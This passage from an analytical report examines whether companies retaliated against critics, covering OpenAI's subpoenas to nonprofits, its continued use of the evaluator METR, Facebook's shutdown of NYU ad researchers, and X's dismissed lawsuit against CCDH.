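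The future of the relationship is less certain. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", three weeks before the criticism appeared. METR's work for the assessment ended on 29 October. By early December neither organisation had announced an end to the relationship, but Anthropic could stop inviting METR back without outsiders noticing for months. If Anthropic gave METR similar access for another assessment, that would be much better evidence that it had not retaliated against METR for the criticism.

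### OpenAI and METR after October 2026

OpenAI kept METR as an evaluator after dismissing three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that also involved METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms in which OpenAI said it intended to conduct two assessments with METR. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits, and can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read the monitoring records. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring, though the two organisations had only a preliminary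 agreement on it.

If OpenAI had wanted to punish METR, it could easily have left the organization off the list. Choosing METR to assess such an important training run is fairly strong evidence against that motive. But OpenAI may also have thought that dropping a respected evaluator so soon after the dismissals would look terrible. In that case, METR's reputation protected it, and a less prominent critic couldn't count on the same protection.

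The new programme was still narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

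The limits on Slack are weak evidence that OpenAI was singling out METR, because they applied to all four assessors. Limits on talking to staff could be stronger evidence. If OpenAI denied METR interviews that it allowed another assessor to hold, it would matter whether it did so because of the design of the work or because of the October dispute.

METR had also criticised OpenAI before without losing its role. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time" reported in 2025 that METR had complained publicly about how little time it had to test the o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI later included METR in its outside testing of GPT-5. METR (2025) also reviewed OpenAI's safety testing for its gpt-oss models. It reported that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft, but that METR's conclusions had stayed the same.

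### Records that would reveal the reason

A good first step is to compare how often a company ends critics' contracts with how often it ends similar contracts held by others. If it normally ends 30 per cent of them, it would end six or more of ten critics' contracts by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. The contracts have to be similar in length, cost and quality of work, and each decision should count once. Sama's 1,108 redundancies followed from one decision by Meta, so they should count as one piece of evidence about Meta's motive.

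Dated plans can show whether the company had decided to end the work before the criticism. A GlobalLogic schedule from 2024 forecasting how many raters it would need in August 2025 would support its explanation, especially if it also said how the company would choose whom to keep. A schedule from July 2025 would be much less useful, because the dispute was well under way by then. Meta's equivalent would be written complaints about Sama's standards from before the newspaper reports. Poor reviews that began only after the reports could reflect either new information or a search for a reason to end the contract.

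Whether the company hires a replacement can also help show if its stated reason is true. A company that blames its budget would not normally hire someone else to do the same work at the same price. If it blames performance, a replacement is expected, and the useful comparison is with how it treated uncritical contractors whose work was just as poor. For evaluators, the terms of the old and new contracts also need comparing. If a developer replaced METR with a consultancy that had no right to publish, it would still have an outside evaluator, but the public would learn much less.

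## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Outsiders often have to guess why a company let a contract lapse. A subpoena gives them more evidence of motive, because it lists the company's demands in writing and they can compare each one with the company's stated reason.

In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure its business. It said it wanted to know whether they had links to Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the plan. Several said OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate them.

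### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether there was a charitable trust to enforce, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but acknowledged a public interest in the outcome.

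People outside a lawsuit can offer a court their views in an amicus brief. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* counted two such briefs in Musk's case against OpenAI, one from Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. Encode supported some of Musk's arguments.

In February 2025, investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a sham intended to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring. It described the bid as the latest step in a harassment campaign that also included press attacks, lawsuits and Musk's support for a six-month pause in AI development. In August, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025).

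The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal basis for seeking evidence about Musk's conduct, including from people who were not parties to the case. The counterclaims did not accuse any of the seven nonprofits of taking part in that conduct.

### The seven groups

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the subpoena recipients as Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). None was a party to Musk's lawsuit.

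Most of the subpoenaed nonprofits had campaigned publicly on OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project, whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, had helped publish a 50-page report called The OpenAI Files and organised an open letter that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The San Francisco Foundation wanted California's attorney general to put OpenAI's charitable assets under independent governance. CANI had supported a state bill that could have hindered the restructuring.

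Encode was the only one of the seven known to have filed a brief. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces a post in which Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, wrote that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed one. Page was not a neutral observer, because he had worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing the restructuring, but court records would make his claim about the briefs easy to check.

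*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August. A process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a personal subpoena that month, and FLI received one on 2 October.

The timing of the subpoenas fits either side's account, since OpenAI would probably have served them around then whether it wanted evidence or wanted to distract its opponents. That summer, both sides in the Musk case were gathering evidence, California's legislature was debating SB 53, the AI safety bill that Encode supported, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

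### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena, and Mowshowitz transcribed them. Six concern Musk, other suspected collaborators or a bid for OpenAI, and the other three are much broader.

| Documents requested from Calvin | Limited to suspected collaborators or bids? |
|---|---|
| 1. Musk's involvement in forming Encode | Yes |
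| 2. Coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg on advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3. Communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4. Actual or possible funding from Musk | Yes |
| 5. All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6. OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7. SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | No |
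| 8. Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9. Musk's 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Johnston's subpoena was similar but did not mention SB 53. It sought all of The Midas Project's funding sources and all its documents about OpenAI's governance, structure and potential investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI did not explicitly ask for such a list, but it could have compiled one from the group's correspondence on the subject.

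LASST's subpoena reportedly covered two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's restructuring.

### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon argued that Encode had entered the dispute voluntarily. It was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and it had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and stressed that it contained no accusation against Encode and carried no penalty. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* summarized his response and also gave evidence preservation as a reason for the subpoena.

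He gave a different explanation for subpoenaing the groups that had not filed a brief. He said several organisations, some newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating with him. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, similarly said the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

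Kwon also defended how OpenAI had served Calvin. A sheriff's deputy had arrived as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. A visit from a deputy can be frightening, but it is weak evidence of a wish to intimidate, because people commonly receive personal subpoenas at home.

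### The critics' case

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. In his view, a subpoena to Encode about Musk might have been a good-faith request, but OpenAI went further by demanding Calvin's own messages about a bill that would regulate the company. Those could include messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

Page thought the groups' shared opposition to the restructuring explained the subpoenas better than any connection to Musk's case. All four groups he discussed had joined campaigns against OpenAI's plans and publicly criticised Musk. He regarded the subpoenas as either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and noted that either way, legal fees made criticism more expensive.

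Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career by saying so, and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He objected to OpenAI's tactics even though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company. His post does not show why OpenAI chose those tactics, and he did not claim to know.

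### Whether OpenAI had grounds to subpoena anyone

OpenAI may have had good reason to subpoena a group and still have asked it for far too much. It had stronger reasons to subpoena some groups than others.

Encode had chosen to file an amicus brief in the case. If Musk had secretly paid for it, the payment could have affected how much weight the brief deserved and supported OpenAI's claim that he was running a campaign against it. Page accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. But he said Encode's brief had already disclosed funding information, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of the groups would be relevant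 to the lawsuit.

Kwon had little reason to suspect Encode for siding with Musk. Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups also opposed the restructuring, as *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* reported. With so much independent opposition, a safety group's joining in is very weak evidence that Musk was paying it.

OpenAI had better grounds for asking FLI about Musk. Musk had donated $10 million to FLI in 2015. He also signed the open letter FLI organised in 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. In its counterclaims, OpenAI treated his support for the pause as part of his campaign against the company. OpenAI could reasonably ask about these specific connections, though they do not show that Musk directed FLI's later criticism of OpenAI.

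Much less evidence connected Musk with The Midas Project. Johnston pointed out that its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to accept a denial, but it could have started with a short written question. Johnston said he would happily have answered one about Musk's funding.

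In CANI's case, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the name came from their street, which had once been called Tesla Street. The mistake suggests that someone at OpenAI, or working for it, really was looking for a connection to Musk and could become suspicious on very little evidence. OpenAI also filed a complaint with California's political ethics regulator, accusing CANI of breaking lobbying laws and having hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

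### When criticism is the reason for suspicion

By Kwon's account, OpenAI would not have subpoenaed the groups if they had not opposed the restructuring, because it would have had no reason to suspect them. This does not establish retaliation, since OpenAI may have treated the criticism as a clue to Musk's involvement. The subpoenas were retaliatory if OpenAI also wanted to deter the criticism or punish the groups for it.

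A good comparison would be an organisation that had not criticised OpenAI but showed equally strong signs of a link to Musk. Meta is the closest known candidate, because OpenAI had evidence that Musk had discussed his bid with Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. But in 2024 Meta had urged California to stop the restructuring, so it was a critic as well as a competitor.

OpenAI also seems to have left some critics alone. The Tech Oversight Project published The OpenAI Files with The Midas Project but had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025. The San Francisco Foundation belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which has more than 60 members. In December the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, awarded $450,000 to another member, PICO California. PICO said the grant did not restrict its advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, according to The Chronicle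 of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

These examples are evidence against OpenAI having a policy of punishing every critic. They are weaker evidence about its treatment of the seven groups, because a company that wanted to deter criticism might concentrate on the most effective campaigners and try to win over the rest. OpenAI's reasons for choosing each group would be more informative, but it has publicly explained only a few of its choices.

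### How well the demands fitted the purpose

Requests 1 to 4 and request 8 follow fairly directly from OpenAI's stated aim of finding out whether Musk or another competitor was behind the criticism. Request 9 concerns the bid at the centre of the counterclaims. Even these requests could have been narrower. Mowshowitz, who was highly critical of the subpoenas, objected to the breadth of several requests but thought the one about funding from Musk was reasonable.

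The demand for all of Encode's funders is harder to justify because it would have identified even small donors with no interest in any AI company. But Musk could have funded Encode through an intermediary, which a question only about direct donations would have missed, and OpenAI said it was also interested in other competitors. OpenAI could still have asked only about large donations, or asked Encode to show the names to outside lawyers in confidence.

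Request 6 fits the aim poorly. OpenAI did not need Encode's files to learn about its own governance. Requests 2 and 3 already covered coordination and communications with the suspected collaborators, so request 6 mainly added documents that did not involve those collaborators. A few of these documents might have contained indirect signs of Musk's influence, but most would probably have shown only what Encode was planning and whom it was talking to. The similar demand to The Midas Project could have exposed former OpenAI employees who were confidential sources for The OpenAI Files.

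The SB 53 request is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. The bill was not an issue in Musk's lawsuit, and it would regulate xAI as well as OpenAI. Kwon replied that OpenAI was asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. But the request covered everything Calvin had about SB 53 and mentioned Musk's involvement only as an example. A request limited to Musk's involvement would have been enough to answer Kwon's question.

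Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard language and lawyers on each side normally negotiate a narrower request. Lawyers do often begin this way, so broad wording alone is weak evidence of retaliation. However, changing "all" would not have fixed this request, because it asked about the bill itself. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 requires the side issuing a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden on the recipient, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted in a case involving Twitter. That duty applies from the start, and a small nonprofit may need to hire a lawyer just to begin negotiating.

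OpenAI also had a political interest in this information. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. But Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that, while the bill was under negotiation, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. His messages to legislators would have been useful to a company lobbying for such a change. If OpenAI wanted them for that reason, it was misusing the lawsuit to gather political intelligence, but it may not have wanted to punish Calvin.

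The subpoenas may also have resulted from carelessness. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave like this, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. If so, OpenAI's leaders may not have intended to intimidate anyone. Mowshowitz thought Kwon had undermined this explanation by defending the requests instead of apologising for them. Kwon's defence shows that OpenAI stood by the subpoenas once it knew about the objections. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the SB 53 request or why, since companies are often reluctant to admit mistakes during litigation.

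The need to preserve evidence does not explain the subpoenas' breadth either. A company worried that a group might delete documents can send a letter asking it to keep them, without using a subpoena to demand that it hand them over.

### What the subpoenas cost

Calvin said free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Grimmelmann told Field that complying with such requests would require expensive searches and that fighting them in court would be just as costly. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. He also compared the subpoenas to Musk's own litigation against nonprofits critical of X, including one suit that a court dismissed as an attempt to punish speech.

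When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This is a serious problem for a group that criticises large companies. But insurers might also have refused after a much narrower subpoena, so the refusals do not show that the breadth of OpenAI's demands caused the harm.

The subpoenas worried people who were not hostile to OpenAI, including Robert Ross, who had served on a temporary commission advising the company on its charitable work. He called them "distressing" and was troubled by what they signalled to other nonprofits. The campaign against the restructuring continued despite the subpoenas. In May 2026 the coalition asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI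 Coalition* (2026).

### How OpenAI responded when recipients refused

Encode formally objected and told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said the company never replied to the objection. Kwon's account was slightly different. He said that the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI is not known to have filed a motion to compel any of the seven groups to comply, and no court is known to have ruled on whether their subpoenas were too broad.

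OpenAI pursued Meta much harder. It subpoenaed the company in June 2025 and, after Meta objected in July, asked for a court order in August, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. Meta argued that the request was too burdensome and that OpenAI should ask the investors who had actually joined the bid, Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI had a better reason to pursue Meta's documents than the nonprofits', because it already knew that Musk and Zuckerberg had discussed the bid. It may also have decided that the nonprofits' documents were not worth a court fight, especially after their denials. Its greater effort to get Meta's documents therefore does not by itself show that it served the nonprofits mainly to burden them.

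The court's response gave OpenAI another reason to stop. The court had initially allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid, but in August a judge said it was reconsidering because of the scope of OpenAI's requests. By 29 August a magistrate judge had ruled that further evidence-gathering about the bid and Meta's role would have to wait, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. Calvin cited the court's criticism to support his complaint. The criticism shows that a judge was concerned about OpenAI's overreach in the case, but the ruling did not decide whether Encode's subpoena was lawful or what had motivated it.

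If OpenAI had tried to enforce the subpoenas, the groups could have raised a First Amendment defence. Although OpenAI is a private company, the amendment can apply when a court orders someone to disclose political associations. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California protected internal campaign communications from disclosure in a lawsuit. Under that decision, a group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from associating with it or speaking freely. The side seeking the documents must then show that the documents are highly relevant, its request is carefully tailored and it can't get the information elsewhere.

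OpenAI would have had particular trouble showing that its SB 53 request was carefully tailored. It could also have looked for contacts between Musk and the groups in Musk's own emails, an obvious place to start, though they might not have revealed contacts made through intermediaries. A magistrate judge had held in July that Musk was responsible for producing his business emails from across his companies, according to Law360's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025).

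### What has emerged about Musk and the groups

No public document shows that Musk funded or directed any of the seven groups' criticism of OpenAI. This is only modest evidence that he did not, because Encode refused to produce its records and Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted. But OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to publicise any link it found. Its page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI* accuses Musk of coordinating with Zuckerberg and of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, but does not mention the nonprofits.

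OpenAI continued to pursue its wider case against Musk in April 2026, when Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Reuters noted that the request also covered Musk's associates and that Zuckerberg had not joined the 2025 bid.

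Musk's lawsuit went to trial later that month. On 18 May a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict, OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, and Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The verdict was based on the timing of Musk's suit, so it did not resolve the groups' criticism of the restructuring or establish why OpenAI had subpoenaed them.

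The trial could have produced internal messages about the subpoenas, but none are publicly known. The exhibits The Verge described early in the trial came from OpenAI's first years, long before the dispute with the nonprofits. An email from the summer of 2025 explaining why OpenAI wanted Calvin's messages about SB 53 would be much more useful, but attorney-client privilege might keep it out of court if OpenAI's lawyers wrote it.

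More evidence could emerge from OpenAI's counterclaims. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk filed his answer to them in August 2026 and denied having been "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board.

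## Two cases, from Facebook and X, in which an outside authority tested the stated reason

No court ruled on why OpenAI subpoenaed its nonprofit critics, and no outside body is known to have examined why Midjourney banned Reid Southen for testing its image generator. Courts and other outside bodies seldom examine a company's reasons in disputes between AI companies and critics, but they did in two older disputes over social media.

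In August 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, rejected a legal justification Facebook gave for closing researchers' accounts. In March 2024 a federal judge found that X, formerly Twitter, had sued a nonprofit to punish it for criticism. Facebook's owner, Meta, also develops AI models, and X merged in 2025 with xAI, the maker of Grok.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

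The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU), studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations, which give clues about whom an advertiser is targeting. Its lead researcher, Laura Edelson, wrote in a post reproduced by Verdict that the team also studied Facebook's apparent amplification of partisan misinformation.

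Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and a colleague, Damon McCoy, said Facebook also closed the account of a lead engineer on the project.

Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, set out Facebook's case. The extension had collected usernames and links to profiles, including data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had told the researchers in summer 2020, before they launched the extension, that the tool would break its terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. It later offered them a privacy-protected dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 US election, which it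 called more comprehensive than their own, but they declined.

Facebook also had reason to be wary of academics collecting its users' data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app built by a Cambridge University researcher. Techdirt (2020) suggested that this history might explain Facebook's aggressive legal response to the NYU project.

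The researchers replied that they had taken precautions to avoid collecting users' names, ID numbers and friend lists, and that the volunteers had joined willingly (Ingram, 2021, *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*). According to a U.S. Senate letter to Facebook (2021), independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the ad's frame. Both sides' descriptions may be accurate. An ad's frame shows which account placed it, so the extension could have recorded advertisers' names without their consent while collecting none of private people's posts.

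### The FTC's answer

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order came from a 2012 settlement of claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy. The FTC amended it in 2020 as part of a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. Readers of Clark's post could easily have concluded that Facebook had no choice.

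If the law had required Facebook to close the accounts, the company would have had a very strong defence against a charge of retaliation. It would have had to close them whatever the researchers had published, so their criticism could not have been a but-for cause.

Facebook soon gave up that defence. *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research* reported that Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told Wired the order was not a reason to disable the accounts. He said the order required Facebook to create rules for a privacy programme, and that the researchers had broken those rules.

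The FTC responded on 5 August. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer-protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the order had required the closures (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He wrote that Facebook was free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had also failed to warn the FTC that it would cite the order, although its general counsel had promised timely communication a week earlier.

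The FTC was not entirely neutral, since it had sued Facebook in 2020 over an alleged monopoly. But it was well placed to interpret its own order, and Facebook had already conceded the point.

### Whether the closures were retaliation

Levine's letter established that Facebook had chosen to close the accounts, but not why. He wrote that it was not the FTC's role to settle disputes between Facebook and third parties, and said only that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

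The incorrect legal reason is some evidence of pretext, because a company hiding its real motive would benefit from blaming a regulator. But Facebook had also accused the researchers of scraping (copying data automatically), and it never changed that explanation. It may have also cited the order to make an unpopular decision look unavoidable, or its staff may have misunderstood what the order required.

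Facebook's earlier conduct supports its account. According to its own timeline, it objected to the extension before the researchers launched it, and so before they could have published findings from it. In October 2020 it also sued BrandTotal, an advertising-analytics company, over a browser extension that collected data about ads. BrandTotal was not known as a critic of Facebook, so the case is a useful comparison, though BrandTotal's extension collected more personal information than NYU said its extension did.

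The effects of the closures fit Facebook's explanation less well. Fortune (2021) reported that the researchers lost access to Facebook's archive of political ads but said their extension was still sending them data. Facebook had cut off a source it approved of, while the collection it objected to continued. However, closing accounts is a common penalty for breaking a platform's terms, and Facebook may have hoped it would persuade the researchers to stop.

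Edelson believed Facebook was silencing the team for drawing attention to problems on its platform. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, whose author had discussed the issue with Facebook staff for years, argued that the company also considered how such research would affect its reputation and finances. If so, Facebook may have had mixed motives. Retaliation remains unproven because no public document from the people who made the decision settles the question.

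### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation online. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, CCDH disputed his claim that hate speech there had fallen. In February 2023 it published *Toxic Twitter*, which estimated that ten banned accounts Musk had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

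X sued CCDH on 31 July 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) described four claims, all about how CCDH had obtained its data:

- **Breach of contract:** X said that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping. CCDH's report stated that it had used a tool called SNScrape to gather 9,615 tweets from the ten accounts.
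- **Unauthorised access:** X said that CCDH had used another organisation's login to enter Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media posts. X sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law.
- **Interference with a contract, and inducing its breach:** These two claims alleged that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its promise to X to keep the data secure.

X's lawyers told Judge Charles Breyer that the case was about data security. A company can reasonably object to someone borrowing a password, and X was suing other scrapers at the time, including Bright Data, which it accused of copying and selling millions of records. But X also alleged that CCDH had used the data to mislead the public and drive away advertisers. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had made false statements.

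### How the anti-SLAPP law works

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", can punish a critic through legal costs even if the suit fails. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, a defendant who gets such claims struck early can usually recover legal fees from the plaintiff.

The defendant must first show that the claims arise from an act furthering free speech on a public issue. If it does, the plaintiff must show a reasonable probability of winning. When the defendant argues only that the claims are legally inadequate, a federal court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim.

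CCDH passed the first step because Breyer held that collecting data for its reports was a form of newsgathering, which the law protects along with publication. The second step would address whether CCDH had broken a contract while collecting the data.

X's contract and interference claims failed at that step, mainly because of the damages it sought. Under California law, a party that breaks a contract generally owes damages only for losses it could have foreseen when it made the agreement. CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, when it could not have foreseen that Musk would buy the company and restore banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after CCDH reported on those accounts.

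The First Amendment was another obstacle. A company can't avoid the strict requirements of defamation law by suing for breach of contract to recover money it lost because people believed a critical report. Breyer contrasted X's claim with a case in which activists had infiltrated Planned Parenthood's meetings and secretly recorded its staff. Planned Parenthood could recover what it spent to prevent further infiltration, because it would probably have needed to spend that money even if the activists had published nothing. It could not recover losses caused by the public's reaction to the videos.

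The anti-SLAPP law does not apply to federal claims, so Breyer considered the hacking claim under the ordinary rules for dismissal. He dismissed it because X had not alleged any technological harm, such as damaged files. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024) reported that he also dismissed X's claims against the European Climate Foundation, whose Brandwatch login CCDH had allegedly used.

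### How the judge inferred X's purpose

California's Supreme Court held in *Equilon Enterprises v. Consumer Cause* (2002) that a defendant can win an anti-SLAPP motion without proving that the plaintiff meant to silence anyone, so granting the motion is not a finding of retaliation. But Breyer explicitly found retaliation, writing that "[t]his case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He thought X might also have wanted to discourage other critics.

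Much of his reasoning rested on the damages. X sought "at least tens of millions of dollars" for advertising it had lost after companies read CCDH's work. Its lawyers conceded at a hearing that X had not alleged it would have lost any advertising if CCDH had scraped the tweets but never published a report. X alleged only that investigating the alleged misuse of Brandwatch had cost it more than $5,000, the minimum loss the hacking law requires. X was therefore seeking the tens of millions for the effects of the criticism, not for the security problem.

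At the same hearing, X proposed adding the cost of investigating and preventing scraping to its contract claim. Breyer was unconvinced, because CCDH had collected public tweets and stated in its report which tool it used and how many tweets it gathered, so X had little to investigate. CCDH also had not done the kind of large-scale commercial scraping that can overload a company's servers, as X had alleged in its case against Bright Data. Breyer refused to let X amend the claim, partly because he suspected that X wanted to prolong the case and increase CCDH's costs.

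Plaintiffs naturally ask for compensation for their largest loss, so a company that cared about both security and its reputation might have sought the same damages. This weakens the inference from the size of the claim, but it does not explain why X relied so heavily on accusations that CCDH had misled people while avoiding a defamation claim. When Breyer asked about that choice, X's lawyers said they "simply did not bring it".

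Breyer acknowledged that one could imagine X suing CCDH even if CCDH had published nothing, and he did not find that X would have refrained. His finding about purpose therefore doesn't fully answer the but-for question, although it easily meets the looser test of whether criticism was a contributing factor.

He also accepted that X had a reasonable business interest in preventing unflattering conclusions about its platform. In this case, the commercial motive was the reason for the retaliation, because X sued its critic to protect its advertising revenue from criticism.

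The suit may have frightened people who were not involved in it. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found over 100 studies of X had stalled, changed direction or ended. More than half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them. The survey is better evidence of the harm from fear of litigation than of X's motive, and it does not isolate the effect of this suit.

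### The appeal and the Media Matters case

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The digital-rights group EFF and other civil-liberties organisations asked the court to uphold Breyer's decision in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). At a hearing in 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and no ruling was known by early December. The Ninth Circuit could also affirm the dismissal on damages grounds without endorsing Breyer's view of X's purpose.

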